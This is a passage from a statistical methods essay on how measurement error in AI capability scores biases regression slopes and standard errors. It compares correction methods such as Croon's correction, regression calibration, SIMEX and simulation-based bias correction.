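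Skrondal and Laake's method is also hard to apply in practice. Hoshino and Bentler (2011) point out in *Bias in Factor Score Regression and a Simple Solution* that it requires the analyst to decide beforehand which factors are outcomes and which are predictors. Liu and colleagues think it impractical and potentially confusing to maintain several sets of scores for different purposes. A public index usually publishes one score per model, which other researchers then use both as an outcome and as a predictor.

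### Item-response scores

Most AI capability scores come from a logistic curve, while Skrondal and Laake's proof assumes a straight line. Thomas and Lu (2005), in *Two-Step Regression with Latent Variables, Revisited*, studied how far the result carries over to item response theory, in work for a Statistics Canada symposium. They found that two conditions on the scores are enough for consistent slopes, provided that the usual assumptions about independent errors also hold:

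- Each predictor score must be the expected value of the latent variable given the results on all the predictors' tests.
- The outcome scores must be unbiased at every level of true ability.

The posterior mean under a correct prior meets the condition for a single predictor. But none of the common item-response scores meets the condition for an outcome, because none is exactly unbiased at every level of ability. So when an unshrunken AI capability score is the outcome, the zero bias in the running example is an approximation, and it is least accurate for results near 0% or 100%.

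Thomas and Lu then measured the biases by simulating 500 datasets of 300 people each. When the outcome was known exactly and a posterior-mean score was the only predictor, the slopes were nearly correct. They were 3% too low with five yes-or-no questions, 1% too low with twenty, and correct to the nearest percentage point with questions that had three or five answer categories.

The same regressions understated R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictor explains, by 37% with five yes-or-no questions and by 20% with five questions of five categories each. Shrinkage rescales a score without removing its noise, so it can correct the slope but not the score's correlation with the outcome. In the running example, a true R² of 0.50 would appear as 0.40 with either kind of score.

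Adding another latent predictor caused a new problem. Thomas and Lu gave two abilities equal effects on an exactly known outcome and scored each ability from its own five questions, as testing agencies typically do. With five answer categories per question, the average bias in the slopes depended on the correlation between the abilities:

| Correlation between the abilities | Scored separately | Scored jointly |
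|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% too high | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 16% too low | 2% too low |

If the two abilities have correlation r and both scores have a shrinkage weight of 0.8, the covariances imply that scoring the abilities separately multiplies each slope by (1 + r) / (1 + 0.8r). This factor is 1.07 when r is 0.5 and 0.83 when r is −0.5, close to the simulated biases. When the abilities are correlated, a result on one test is also evidence about the other ability. Separate scoring does not use that evidence, so each slope includes part of the other ability's effect.

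This also explains an apparent disagreement about Skrondal and Laake's method. *Factor Score Path Analysis* warns that analysts cannot use it when the predictors are correlated, while Thomas and Lu describe it as consistent in that case. The warning applies if the analyst scores each predictor separately. Thomas and Lu assume that the analyst estimates all the predictors jointly.

In a final comparison, the outcome was also latent and the two predictors had a correlation of 0.5. Separate posterior-mean scores for all three variables gave slopes 9.8% too low with five questions per variable and 5.1% too low with ten. Simple averages gave similar biases of 9.7% and 4.9%, so the more sophisticated scores had no advantage when the analyst used the wrong kind for a variable's role in the regression.

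### Capability and release date in one regression

Many studies of AI need both capability and time as predictors, because newer models tend to be more capable and other conditions also change over the years. Suppose that the true relationship is

y = βθ + δt + e

Here t is the release date, rescaled to a variance of 1, and its correlation with true ability is 0.88, a value chosen for illustration. Multiple regression estimates the capability slope from differences between models of the same date. The variance of true ability among such models is only 1 − 0.88² = 0.2256, while the variance of the noise is still 0.25. The unshrunken score's slope is therefore

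0.2256 / (0.2256 + 0.25) × β = 0.47β

With capability as the only predictor, the slope was 0.8β. The ratio of the slope to β follows a formula that Jerzak and Jessee give for any predictor with classical error. In *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates*, Song and Hong (2026) call this ratio the residualized reliability, which is the share of true variance in the scores after the analyst removes what the other predictors explain.

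Much of the missing effect moves to the date coefficient. If two models have the same score but different release dates, the later one is probably more capable, because the score is noisy and later models are better on average. The best linear estimate of true ability is 0.47 times the score plus 0.46 times the date, both measured from their means. The estimated date coefficient is therefore δ + 0.46β. If β is 1 and the date has no effect of its own, the analyst will find coefficients of 0.47 for capability and 0.46 for date, and might conclude that they matter equally.

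The next table shows how the results change with the correlation when the overall reliability stays at 0.8. The last column gives the part of β that the regression adds to the date coefficient.

| Correlation of true ability with date | Capability slope, unshrunken score | Capability slope, score shrunken towards one global mean | Added to the date coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80β | 1.00β | 0 |
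| 0.50 | 0.75β | 0.94β | 0.13β |
| 0.70 | 0.67β | 0.84β | 0.23β |
| 0.88 | 0.47β | 0.59β | 0.46β |
| 0.95 | 0.28β | 0.35β | 0.68β |

Ordinary shrinkage no longer removes the bias. It rescales the score, which raises the capability slope from 0.47β to 0.59β but leaves the date coefficient unchanged. Thomas and Lu warn that even jointly estimated posterior means do not give consistent slopes once the regression includes an exactly measured predictor. To give unbiased slopes here, shrinkage would have to pull each model's score toward the ability expected at its release date, keeping only 0.47 of the distance between them. Plausible values need similar information about the second-stage variables.

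Song and Hong derive a formula for the bias in the coefficient of an exactly measured predictor, and it gives the same 0.46β in this example. The bias disappears if the score has no error, if capability has no effect on the outcome, or if capability and date are unrelated. Otherwise its size depends on all three, so high overall reliability is not enough to prevent it. With a reliability of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.88, the capability slope is still 19% too low, and the date coefficient gains 0.17β.

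Jacob and Rothstein cite an example from labour economics, where studies of the wage gap between black and white workers often include a test score to compare people of equal ability. A 2012 paper by Junker and colleagues found that ignoring the measurement error in individual ability would overstate the remaining gap by nearly 50%. As in the date example, adjusting for the noisy score removes only part of the effect of ability, and the coefficient of a variable correlated with ability picks up the rest. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) makes the same argument for causal studies, where adjusting for a sum score or an item-response score does not fully control for the trait it measures.

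The transferred effect can also mask a real change over time. Suppose prices rise with capability but fall over time among equally capable models, which is the kind of change a price index such as Zhu's is meant to detect. If β is 1 and the true date coefficient δ is −0.50, the estimated date coefficient is −0.04, so almost none of the fall in prices appears in the results.

This example combines a strong correlation with fairly noisy scores. The bias would be smaller in a broad sample of well-tested models. If true ability had a standard deviation of 15 ECI points and scores had a standard error of 1.9 points, the estimated capability slope would be 93% of its true value even at a correlation of 0.88. Doubling the standard error would reduce that to 78%.

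## When are the second stage's standard errors too small?

A trend line's slope can be right on average even when its interval is misleading. Plug-in estimation does not always make the interval too narrow, though. When the capability score is the outcome and each model's measurement error is independent of the others, the ordinary standard error already includes most of the effect of that error.

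### Independent noise in the outcome

Suppose that true ability follows θ = α + γx + e, where x is the release date, and that the analyst has unshrunken scores θ + u. The regression's residuals then contain both e and u. If e has variance σ² and u has variance v, the residual variance is σ² + v, and the ordinary standard error follows from it:

standard error² = residual variance / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the average release date. Noisier scores produce larger residuals and so a wider interval. If σ² and v are both 0.25, the standard error is 1.41 times what it would be if scores were measured without error, which is the correct increase. An analyst who simulated extra score noise and added its variance would count the noise twice.

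This works less well when some scores are more precise than others, as in the ECI. The formula uses one residual variance for all models, but the earliest and latest models have the most influence on the slope. For example, suppose 11 models are released at equal intervals, and the residual variance is 4 for two of them and 1 for the rest. The ordinary standard error is about 22% too small if the two noisy scores belong to the first and last models, and about 23% too large if they belong to the two models next to the middle one.

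Heteroscedasticity-robust standard errors allow the residual variance to differ between models, but the basic version tends to be too small in samples of a few dozen. Another option is weighted regression with weights of 1 / (σ² + vᵢ), where vᵢ is the error variance of model i's score and σ² is the variance of the scatter around the line from other sources. Weights of 1 / vᵢ would be wrong because they ignore this other scatter.

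### Errors that move together

The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the scores, in which model i has the weight wᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(x − x̄)². Let S be the covariance matrix of the score errors, so that Sᵢⱼ is the covariance between the errors of models i and j. Then

variance of the slope = σ² / Σ(x − x̄)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ Sᵢⱼ

With independent errors, only the terms where i equals j remain. Shared score error, which arises because many scores depend on the same estimated benchmark parameters, adds the terms for pairs of different models. What it does to the slope depends on its pattern across release dates. A least-squares fit splits any set of errors into a constant, a straight line and a remainder:

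error of model i = a + b(xᵢ − x̄) + rᵢ

The constant a shifts the whole trend line up or down, and the remainder rᵢ goes into the residuals. Only b changes the slope, and it does so one for one.

When the errors are independent, the same noise produces both b and the remainders, so the scatter of the residuals indicates how large b is likely to be. Shared error can change b without changing the residuals. If the scores overstated progress by exactly 0.1 units a year, the slope would be 0.1 too high but every residual would be the same as with correct scores, so no check on the residuals could find the problem. If b has a standard deviation of τ across repetitions of the measurement, it adds τ² to the slope's variance no matter how many models the analyst includes.

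The scale of the scores is a likely source of such an error. Ho and colleagues set the unit by fixing the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 1. If noise in the WinoGrande results made the unit 10% too small, every estimated difference in ability, and therefore the trend, would be about 10% too large.

Their frontier trend of 0.55 units a year has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, which implies a standard error of about 0.056. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this figure leaves out uncertainty about the scale, and that the scale has a standard error of 10%. The scale then contributes 0.055 to the uncertainty in the slope, and the combined standard error is

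√(0.056² + 0.055²) = 0.078

A symmetric 95% interval would run from about 0.40 to 0.70, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 without the scale error. Four times as many models with a similar spread of dates would cut the standard error without scale error from 0.056 to 0.028, but the combined standard error would fall only to 0.062. An analyst who ignored the scale error would then report an interval of 0.50 to 0.60, when the full interval was 0.43 to 0.67. Scale error cancels in some ratios, such as one slope divided by another on the same scale, but not in an estimate in units per year.

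### Intervals around an attenuated slope

When the predictor is an unshrunken score, a larger sample lowers the confidence interval's coverage, because the interval narrows around a slope that is too small. Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. The table uses a normal approximation for the running example, with a reliability of 0.8, a true slope of 1 and a residual variance of 1 around the true relationship.

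| Number of models | Typical 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.42 to 1.18 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.61 to 0.99 | 47% |
| 400 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 2% |

Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, proved a general version of this for economists who use machine-learning output as a predictor. In their analysis, the predictor becomes more precise as the sample grows, at a rate that keeps its error about as important as sampling error. The plug-in interval then has the right width but is centred on the wrong value. They conclude that economists should worry more about this bias than about the standard errors.

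Their simulation had 25,000 observations and a true slope of 2. The yes-or-no predictor was wrong in only 1.2% of cases, yet the nominal 95% interval contained the true slope only about 5% of the time. That error rate makes the estimated slope only about 2.4% too low, but in a sample of that size the bias is more than three standard errors.

Plugging in estimated scores is safe when their measurement error is small relative to the sampling error. For predictors that summarise many data series, Battaglia and colleagues cite Bai and Ng's 2006 condition that the square root of the number of observations must become negligible relative to the number of series. By analogy, the square root of the number of AI models should be much smaller than the number of benchmark results per model. The average model in Ho and colleagues' data had 7.4 results. For a regression on 100 such models, the square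 root is 10, which is not close to negligible relative to 7.4. This is only a rough guide, because the condition describes a limit and gives no cut-off.

Simulations with test scores show the same decline. Kuha and Bakk (2023), in *Two-step estimation of latent trait models*, regressed one latent trait on another, using posterior-mean scores for both. In one setting with four yes-or-no questions per trait, coverage was 37% with 200 people and 6% with 1,000. In their most favourable setting with the same true relationship, which had eight questions per trait, each more informative, coverage fell from 57% to 29%. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the bias from using Bartlett scores throughout grew from less than one standard error with 100 people to about two with 500.

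Tests for whether any relationship exists are much more reliable, because attenuation multiplies the slope by a constant, which leaves a slope of zero unchanged. When the two traits in Kuha and Bakk's simulations were unrelated, the plug-in intervals had coverage of 94% to 96%, so false positives occurred at about the intended rate of 5%.

That reassurance does not extend to the other predictors in a regression. In the earlier regression on capability and release date, which had a correlation of 0.88, part of the capability effect moved to the date coefficient. If date has no effect of its own, and the true capability slope and the residual variance are both 1, a standard 5% test produces a spurious date effect in about 27% of samples of 25 models, 77% of samples of 100, and nearly all samples of 400.

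### The correction for estimated regressors

Economists call a predictor estimated in an earlier step a generated regressor. The predicted values in two-stage least squares are a familiar example, as *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020) points out. Adrian Pagan analysed the problem in 1984, and Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel published a widely used variance correction in 1985.

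In the classical version of the problem, every observation's predictor depends on the same first-stage parameters. Errors in those parameters make the second-stage slope more variable but do not shift its centre in large samples. With capability scores, errors in the benchmarks' estimated difficulties and slopes likewise add variance that the ordinary standard error omits. Noise in each model's own results also attenuates the second-stage slope.

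The correction adds that missing variance:

V = V₂ + G Σ Gᵀ

V₂ is the variance the second-stage estimate would have if the first-stage parameters were known. Σ is the covariance matrix of the first-stage estimates, and G is the rate at which the second-stage estimate changes with each of those parameters. In the scale illustration, which has a single parameter, a 1% change in the scale moves the slope by 0.0055, so G is 0.55. Σ is 0.1², so the added variance is 0.055². Murphy and Topel's version adds terms for the case where both stages use the same data and their errors are correlated.

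Kuha and Bakk measured what happens without the added term. They fixed the measurement parameters at their first-stage estimates and avoided attenuation by fitting the regression directly to the test answers instead of to scores. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 48 settings, with 200 or 1,000 people and four or eight questions per trait.

| Outcome variance that the predictor explains | Share of the slope's variance that V₂ accounts for | Coverage using V₂ alone |
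|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78–99% | 94–96% |
| 20% | 39–44% | 75–83% |
| 40% | Less than a third | 65–74% |

With the full formula, coverage was close to 95% for 1,000 people. For 200 people it ranged from 89% to 100%.

The choice of anchor probably explains much of this pattern. Kuha and Bakk set the unit of each trait by fixing one question's slope at 1, much as Ho and colleagues did with WinoGrande. An error in the unit multiplies the regression slope, so it has no effect on a slope of zero and a large effect on a steep one.

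These results differ from those of Battaglia and colleagues, who found the ordinary standard errors adequate, because the studies examined different kinds of error. Battaglia and colleagues studied cases where each observation's own error dominates, whereas Kuha and Bakk removed the bias from that error to isolate the uncertainty in the shared parameters. Capability scores can have substantial amounts of both. The variance correction accounts only for the uncertainty in the shared parameters, so when the slope is attenuated, it widens the interval but leaves the slope biased.

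Deliberately leaving out the added term can also be justified. Kuha and Bakk note that an analyst may treat the fitted measurement model as the definition of the trait, in which case its parameters have no error. A statement about points per year on the ECI scale of 1 September 2026 could be read this way. The interval would then not account for how the trend might change when Epoch AI refits the index, which most readers of a forecast would want to know.

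### Why a few dozen models are a special case

Large testing programmes have many test-takers for each question, so they can often estimate the questions' parameters precisely. One of Kuha and Bakk's examples fits the measurement model to nearly 59,000 survey respondents from 36 countries, and each country's regression to between 1,000 and 2,000 of them. Uncertainty from the first stage then added almost nothing to the regressions' standard errors. Even in testing, however, *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* warns that treating estimated question parameters as fixed makes the standard errors of ability scores too small, which can end an adaptive test too early.

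The proportions are different for AI, where the 1,324 results that Ho and colleagues used come to about 35 per benchmark. A benchmark result summarises many questions, so it contains more information than one yes-or-no answer, but 35 results are still few for estimating a difficulty and a slope, especially if many of them are near 0% or 100%. Formulas that assume many test-takers and many questions, such as the one in *Standard errors of estimated latent variable scores with estimated structural parameters*, are then hard to rely on without a simulation that matches the actual data.

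The second stage's sample is even smaller, with Epoch AI's lines fitted to 13 reasoning models and ten earlier ones. With ten points, a 95% interval must extend 2.31 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96, which makes it 18% wider. That adjustment assumes the residuals are normal, which ten points are too few to check. It also assumes they are independent, but several of the models come from the same company and may share training data or methods. If their residuals are correlated, the ten models provide less information than ten independent ones would.

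A small sample also weakens any correction that uses the reliability of the scores, because reliability is itself an estimate. *Asymptotic Standard Errors for Reliability Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Sung and Liu, 2025) derives standard errors that account for both the estimated question parameters and the limited sample of people. The paper's simulations support the formulas in moderate to large samples, but a set of frontier models is a small sample.

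### What each bootstrap captures

Bootstrapping can replace some of these formulas, but the result depends on what the analyst resamples and whether each repetition refits the measurement model.

| Resampled | Measurement model | Error captured | Main error left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Kept fixed | Scatter around the regression line, including independent score noise | Shared score error |
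| AI models | Refitted | The same scatter, plus benchmark-parameter error that depends on which models took each test | Choice of benchmarks and questions |
| Benchmarks | Refitted | Score error from the mix of benchmarks, both independent and shared | Scatter of true ability around the regression line |
| Questions within benchmarks | Refitted | Luck with particular questions | Choice of benchmarks and models |

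The first two rows are easy to confuse because both procedures resample the same thing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when an estimator of an AI agent's uncertainty has to be fitted to data, resampling its finished predictions leaves out the variation from fitting it, so the intervals are too narrow. A regression on a downloaded column of capability scores likewise leaves out the variation from estimating those scores.

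Resampling benchmarks comes closest to capturing shared error, but it is awkward with sparse data. A resample of 38 benchmarks omits any given benchmark about 36% of the time. If it omits WinoGrande, the scale used by Ho and colleagues has no anchor, so the analyst must set the scale another way. A model with only four results loses all of them in about 1.5% of resamples and often keeps just two or three.

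Question-level resampling is more common in studies that have answers to individual questions. *AI Cartography* (2026) refits an item-response model to 500 resampled sets of questions to check that its conclusions do not depend on a particular subset. It then combines the estimated slopes by inverse-variance weighting. The usual formula for independent estimates would give a standard error about 22 times smaller than that of a single fit. This would be too small, because all the fits use the same AI models and overlapping questions, and resampling adds no new data.

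*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) resamples questions, then the recorded attempts at each question, and does this 10,000 times. All six models get the same resampled questions, so differences in the questions drawn do not affect comparisons between models. The paper states that its intervals do not describe a broader population of model families or task domains, because the six models and four benchmarks stay the same in every resample. To support a claim about AI models in general, the procedure would also have to resample models in some way.

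*RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, resamples different units for different questions. For its leaderboard intervals, it resamples the 14 held-out tasks, because the uncertainty is about how a given model would do on other tasks. For a correlation between two measures across models, it resamples the 24 (or in some cases 12) models.

An analyst of capability trends usually needs to include both kinds of variation. Resampling models and benchmarks together does this, but it counts the independent noise more than once, so the intervals tend to be too wide. Liu and colleagues instead use a parametric bootstrap, which generates artificial datasets from the fitted model and runs both stages on each one. In their main simulation, the standard errors for their bias-corrected slopes were within 4% of the true variability with 200 or more people and up to 11% too large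 with 100. The method assumes the fitted model is right, so its standard errors don't account for errors in the shape of the benchmark curve or in the assumption of a single ability.

The resampling unit should also be large enough to keep dependent observations together. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* resamples an agent's whole run because all the checkpoints in a run share one outcome. Similarly, an analysis of capability scores would resample whole families of related models. Treating GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro as independent draws, for example, would probably overstate how much information the pair provides about the trend.

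## Can the bias be corrected once the scores exist?

An analyst who knows how noisy the scores are can often correct a biased slope without changing the measurement model. Marcel Croon's 2002 method, the best known in psychometrics, corrects the variances and covariances that the regression uses and leaves the scores themselves unchanged.

### Croon's correction

Suppose that each score equals kθ plus noise with variance v. Then, if the noise is unrelated to θ and y,

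variance of the scores = k² × variance of true ability + v

covariance of the scores with y = k × covariance of true ability with y

For several scores at once, *Mixture Multilevel SEM vs. Multilevel SEM for comparing structural relations across groups* gives the matrix version:

cov(F) = AΛ cov(η) ΛᵀAᵀ + AΘAᵀ

Here F holds the scores and η holds the true abilities. Λ contains the benchmarks' loadings, Θ contains the variances of the benchmarks' noise, and A contains the weights that turn benchmark results into scores. AΛ corresponds to k, and AΘAᵀ corresponds to v.

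To undo the distortion, the analyst subtracts v from the variance of the scores and divides by k², then divides the covariance by k. The ratio of the two results is the corrected slope. In the running example:

| | Unshrunken score | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|
| k | 1 | 0.8 |
| Noise variance v | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Variance of the scores | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Covariance with y | β | 0.8β |
| Uncorrected slope | 0.8β | β |
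| Corrected variance | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected covariance | β | β |
| Corrected slope | β | β |

Both kinds of score now give β, so the analyst no longer has to choose between them based on whether the score is a predictor or an outcome. If the shrunken score is the outcome, dividing its covariance with release date by 0.8 corrects the slope from 0.8γ to γ.

The correction also works when capability and release date are both predictors. Song and Hong note that for Bartlett scores, where k is 1, the correction amounts to subtracting the noise variance from the scores' entry in the covariance matrix. In the example with a correlation of 0.88, this raises the capability slope from 0.47β to β and removes the spurious 0.46β from the date coefficient.

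However, the result then becomes much more sensitive to the assumed noise variance. The next table shows the capability slope when the true noise variance is 0.25 but the analyst subtracts a different amount.

| Noise variance subtracted | Capability as the only predictor | Capability and release date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80β | 0.47β |
| 0.20 | 0.95β | 0.82β |
| 0.25 | 1.00β | 1.00β |
| 0.30 | 1.05β | 1.28β |

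If the analyst subtracted 0.48, which is more than the variance of the scores among models of the same date, the corrected variance would be negative. Song and Hong record such a case as a failed estimation. A negative variance can occur in a small sample even when the assumed noise variance is right, because the observed variance of the scores may be low by chance.

*Factor Score Path Analysis* used simulations to compare Croon's correction with structural equation modelling, which fits the measurement model and the regressions together. With six latent variables and samples of 50 to 300, Croon's correction gave slopes with almost no bias and produced an answer in at least 92% of datasets in every condition. Structural equation modelling produced an answer in as few as 75% of datasets and gave biased slopes in many of the smaller samples.

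When the researchers misspecified the measurement model by assigning one test item to the wrong latent variable, both methods still gave a badly biased slope for that variable, though the bias was smaller with Croon's correction. The method also needs at least three items per latent variable unless the analyst adds further restrictions.

The formulas are for linear measurement models. Hoshino and Bentler prove that their related correction for Bartlett scores is consistent when test results are continuous. For discrete answers, they rely on simulations, in which the correction greatly reduced the bias. Scores from a logistic curve can also be corrected only approximately, because their noise variance changes with ability.

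### When benchmark errors are correlated

Croon's original formulas assume that benchmark results are independent of each other once the measurement model has accounted for ability. AI benchmarks can easily violate this assumption. If two of them test coding, a model that is unusually good at coding for its general ability will score higher than expected on both.

Suppose a score is the average of four benchmark results, each with a noise variance of 1, and true capability also has a variance of 1. The average has a noise variance of 0.25 if the noise is independent across benchmarks, but 0.40 if the noise in every pair has a correlation of 0.2. In the correlated case, an analyst who subtracts 0.25 from the score's variance raises the estimated slope from 0.71β to only 0.87β, where β is the true slope.

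In *Factor Score Regression in Connected Measurement Models Containing Cross-Loadings*, Hayes and Usami (2020) deal with tests that measure more than one latent variable. They had already extended Croon's method to correlated residuals. Such extensions use the off-diagonal entries of Θ, so the analyst must decide which benchmarks' errors may be correlated and estimate those correlations from data. This is difficult with about seven results per AI model.

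Errors shared by the predictor and the outcome are more dangerous, because a partial correction can increase the bias. In the earlier example, identical noise with variance 0.25 in both scores turned a true slope of zero into 0.20. Correcting only the predictor's variance gives a slope of 0.25 / 1 = 0.25, which is further from zero. To remove the bias, the analyst must also know the covariance of the two errors, here 0.25, and subtract it from the covariance of the scores.

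### Using a second capability score

When the score is the only noisy predictor, Croon's correction amounts to dividing its slope by its reliability after adjusting for the other predictors. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* uses this relationship to bound the bias in its estimate of how strongly demand responds to capability. The posterior standard deviation of the scores averages 0.11. Capability has a standard deviation of 0.81 across model versions, but only 0.45 among versions from the same developer after adjusting for the other predictors. The paper puts the reliability at 0.98 across model versions and 0.93 within developers after adjustment, so measurement error shrinks the estimate by at most about 7%.

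The paper also applies a method that needs no estimate of the noise variance. It uses a second capability index as an instrument for the first, which in a simple regression means

slope = Cov(second score, y) / Cov(second score, first score)

If the two scores have independent errors, noise doesn't bias either covariance, so the slope is correct. The paper's estimate rose only slightly, from 2.74 to 2.78 per standard deviation of capability.

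This check works only to the extent that the errors in the two scores are independent. In the running example, if both scores contained the same noise with variance 0.25, the instrumented slope would be β / 1.25 = 0.8β, as biased as the uncorrected slope. Two indices that use some of the same benchmark results will share part of their noise, so agreement between them can make the attenuation look smaller than it is.

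### Regression calibration

In regression calibration, the analyst replaces each predictor score with the expected true ability of a model with that score, then runs the ordinary regression. The calculation is the same as for a shrunken score, but the analyst chooses the mean, μ, towards which the scores shrink. The weight on each score, λ, depends on its standard error and on τ², the variance of true ability around μ. Zhu estimates τ² as the variance of the scores around μ minus the average squared standard error. The method therefore requires unshrunken scores and their standard errors. It also assumes classical, non-differential error, which would not hold if the score and the outcome shared benchmarks.

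The choice of μ matters because capability rises over time. Suppose two models in the running example both score 1.0, but one came out one standard deviation before the average release date and the other one standard deviation after. With a correlation of 0.88 between ability and release date, their expected abilities before testing are −0.88 and 0.88.

| Release date | Calibrated towards one global mean | Calibrated towards the mean for the release date |
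|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation early | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| One standard deviation late | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The early model's score is far above what its date would suggest, so much of the excess is probably luck. In a regression on capability and date, calibrating each score towards the mean for its date gives the correct coefficients, β and δ. Calibrating towards one global mean leaves both coefficients biased, as in the earlier regression on shrunken scores. More generally, the calibration must account for every other predictor in the regression that is related to ability. In Zhu's price index, the estimated annual fall in log prices was 0.75 with a separate mean for each month of entry, 0.79 with a linear trend in the mean and 0.63 with one global mean.

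Calibration handles scores with unequal precision better than subtracting the average noise variance does. In the earlier example based on Zhu's data, one model with a very imprecise score, out of 100 models, cut the slope to 0.68 times its true value. Calibration gives that model a weight of 0.02, so it has little influence. A version of Croon's correction that subtracts the average noise variance would also remove the bias, but the imprecise score would still add noise to the estimate.

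Calibrated scores are shrunken, so they are unsuitable as outcomes unless μ reflects all the predictors. The ordinary standard errors also leave out the uncertainty in μ and λ. Zhu calibrates once before resampling, so the intervals for those estimates reflect only the sampling of prices. *Estimating the variance-covariance matrix of two-step estimates of latent variable models* (2025) describes a simulation-based way to add first-stage uncertainty to the standard errors of two-step estimates.

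### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) estimates the effect of measurement error by adding more of it to the scores. As *Measurement errors in control risk regression* describes, the analyst creates many datasets with extra random error, runs the regression on each and averages the estimates. The analyst repeats this for several amounts of added error, fits a curve to the averages and extends it back to zero measurement error.

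In the running example, the slope is 0.80β with no added noise, 0.67β when the added noise has the same variance as the original error, and 0.57β when it has twice that variance. Zero error corresponds to an added variance of minus one times the original. Extending a straight line fitted to the three points back to that value gives a slope of 0.91β, and a quadratic gives 0.97β.

The extrapolation works less well when the regression includes release date. The same three amounts of noise give capability slopes of 0.47β, 0.31β and 0.23β. The true curve rises steeply towards β as the noise disappears, but a quadratic through those points reaches only 0.72β. The analyst could extrapolate with the exact attenuation formula instead, but in a linear regression this would offer little improvement over Croon's correction.

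SIMEX works with second-stage models that have no simple formula for the bias. *Does Timing Matter?* recommends it to researchers with computational models for this reason, but cautions that it depends on a good estimate of the noise variance and a correct model of the error. Lockwood and McCaffrey (2025), in *Simulation-Extrapolation with Latent Heteroskedastic Error Variance*, examined error whose variance depends on the true ability, as it does for item-response scores. They concluded that SIMEX has no simple solution in that case. The analyst would need to know the noise variance at each model's true ability, but can calculate it only at the estimated ability.

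### A general correction by simulation

Liu and colleagues proposed a correction in January 2026 that covers many more kinds of model. Suppose a biased procedure gives an average estimate of h(β) when the true slope is β. If h is one-to-one, the analyst can find the β for which h(β) equals the estimate from the real data. In the running example, h(β) is 0.8β, so an observed slope of 0.8 implies a true slope of 1.

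For most models nobody has a formula for h, so the method finds the answer by trial and error:

1. Fit the measurement model to the real data, calculate scores and run the uncorrected regression.
2. Guess the true slope and simulate a dataset from the complete model, using the estimated measurement parameters.
3. Score the simulated data and run the same uncorrected regression on them.
4. Raise the guess if the simulated slope is below the observed one, and lower it if it is above.
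5. Repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments, then average the later guesses.

With an observed slope of 0.8 and a first guess of 0.8, the simulated slope would average 0.64. That is 0.16 below the observed slope, so a step size of 0.5 would raise the guess by half that gap, to 0.88. With repetition, the guesses settle around 1. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions and averaged the guesses from the second half, giving the earlier of these slightly more weight.

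The method does not require a particular type of score and applies to any parametric model from which the analyst can simulate data, including item-response models and regressions with interactions. The proof assumes independent observations, a correct model for the whole process, and first-stage and uncorrected second-stage estimates that are roughly normal in large samples. The uncorrected estimates must also respond to changes in the true parameters, because otherwise h has no inverse.

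In the simulation with one latent predictor and one latent outcome, the corrected slopes were within 2% of the true value for all three types of score, even with 100 people. With Bartlett scores, the correction reduced the error in the regression's residual variance from 36% to 4%. Two harder simulations tested models for which choosing the right type of score does not always solve the problem.

| Model | Sample sizes | Bias without correction | Bias with correction |
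|---|---|---|---|
| Two latent predictors and their interaction, continuous test results | 100, 200, 500 | Interaction 32–37% too low | 6% too low with 100 people, about 1% or less with more |
| Four correlated latent predictors, yes-or-no questions | 500, 1,000 | With 1,000 people, from 10% too high to 28% too low | Close to zero |

The corrected estimates varied more between samples than the uncorrected ones, and about as much as those from a joint maximum-likelihood fit. In the first simulation, with Bartlett scores and 100 people, the correction raised the standard deviation of the slope from 0.10 to 0.12. The typical error, which combines bias and random variation, fell only from about 0.13 to 0.12. With 500 people, the typical error fell from about 0.10 to 0.05. A correction therefore helps much more in large samples, where bias makes up most of the uncorrected error.

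Liu and colleagues give no minimum sample size and say that performance in small samples is uncertain. Their smallest sample was 100, and they used at least 500 for yes-or-no questions. A dataset of 179 AI models is within the range they tested for continuous results, but a trend through 10 or 13 frontier models is far below it. The simulated data would also have to reproduce which models have results on which benchmarks and how similar models from the same company are.

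### Scores that preserve correlations

Anderson–Rubin–McDonald scores are constructed to have the same correlations as the latent abilities, so they need no separate correction. Suppose two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, and separate tests measure each with a reliability of 0.8. The ordinary unshrunken scores have a correlation of only 0.4. The correlation-preserving score for the first ability is 0.87 times the unshrunken score for that ability plus 0.05 times the unshrunken score for the second. Swapping the two weights gives the score for the second ability. The new scores have a correlation of 0.5, so regressing one on the other gives the correct standardised slope.

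Bogaert and colleagues compared such regressions with other methods on convergence, bias, efficiency and false positives. They found that correlation-preserving scores outperformed uncorrected factor scores, and recommended them as an alternative to structural equation modelling. To use these scores, the analyst must score all the abilities jointly and needs their full measurement model, including the estimated correlations between abilities.

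Correlation-preserving scores do not help with an exactly measured variable such as price or release date. With a single ability, the correlation-preserving score is the standardised score, so its slope is still 11% too low in the running example. In *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression*, where the outcome was observed, regression scores generally did better than correlation-preserving ones.

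### Which corrections can an analyst run on the ECI today?

If a model's published 90% interval is roughly symmetric, dividing its width by 3.29 gives an approximate standard error, which is enough for some of the corrections.

| Method | Inputs | Possible from published ECI values and intervals? |
|---|---|---|
| Croon's correction with the ECI as the only noisy variable | Average noise variance | Approximately |
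| Croon's correction with another score that shares benchmarks | Covariances between the errors | No |
| Regression calibration | Each model's standard error and its expected ability given the other predictors | Approximately |
| SIMEX | Each model's standard error | Approximately |
| Liu and colleagues' correction | Benchmark results and a complete simulation model | No |
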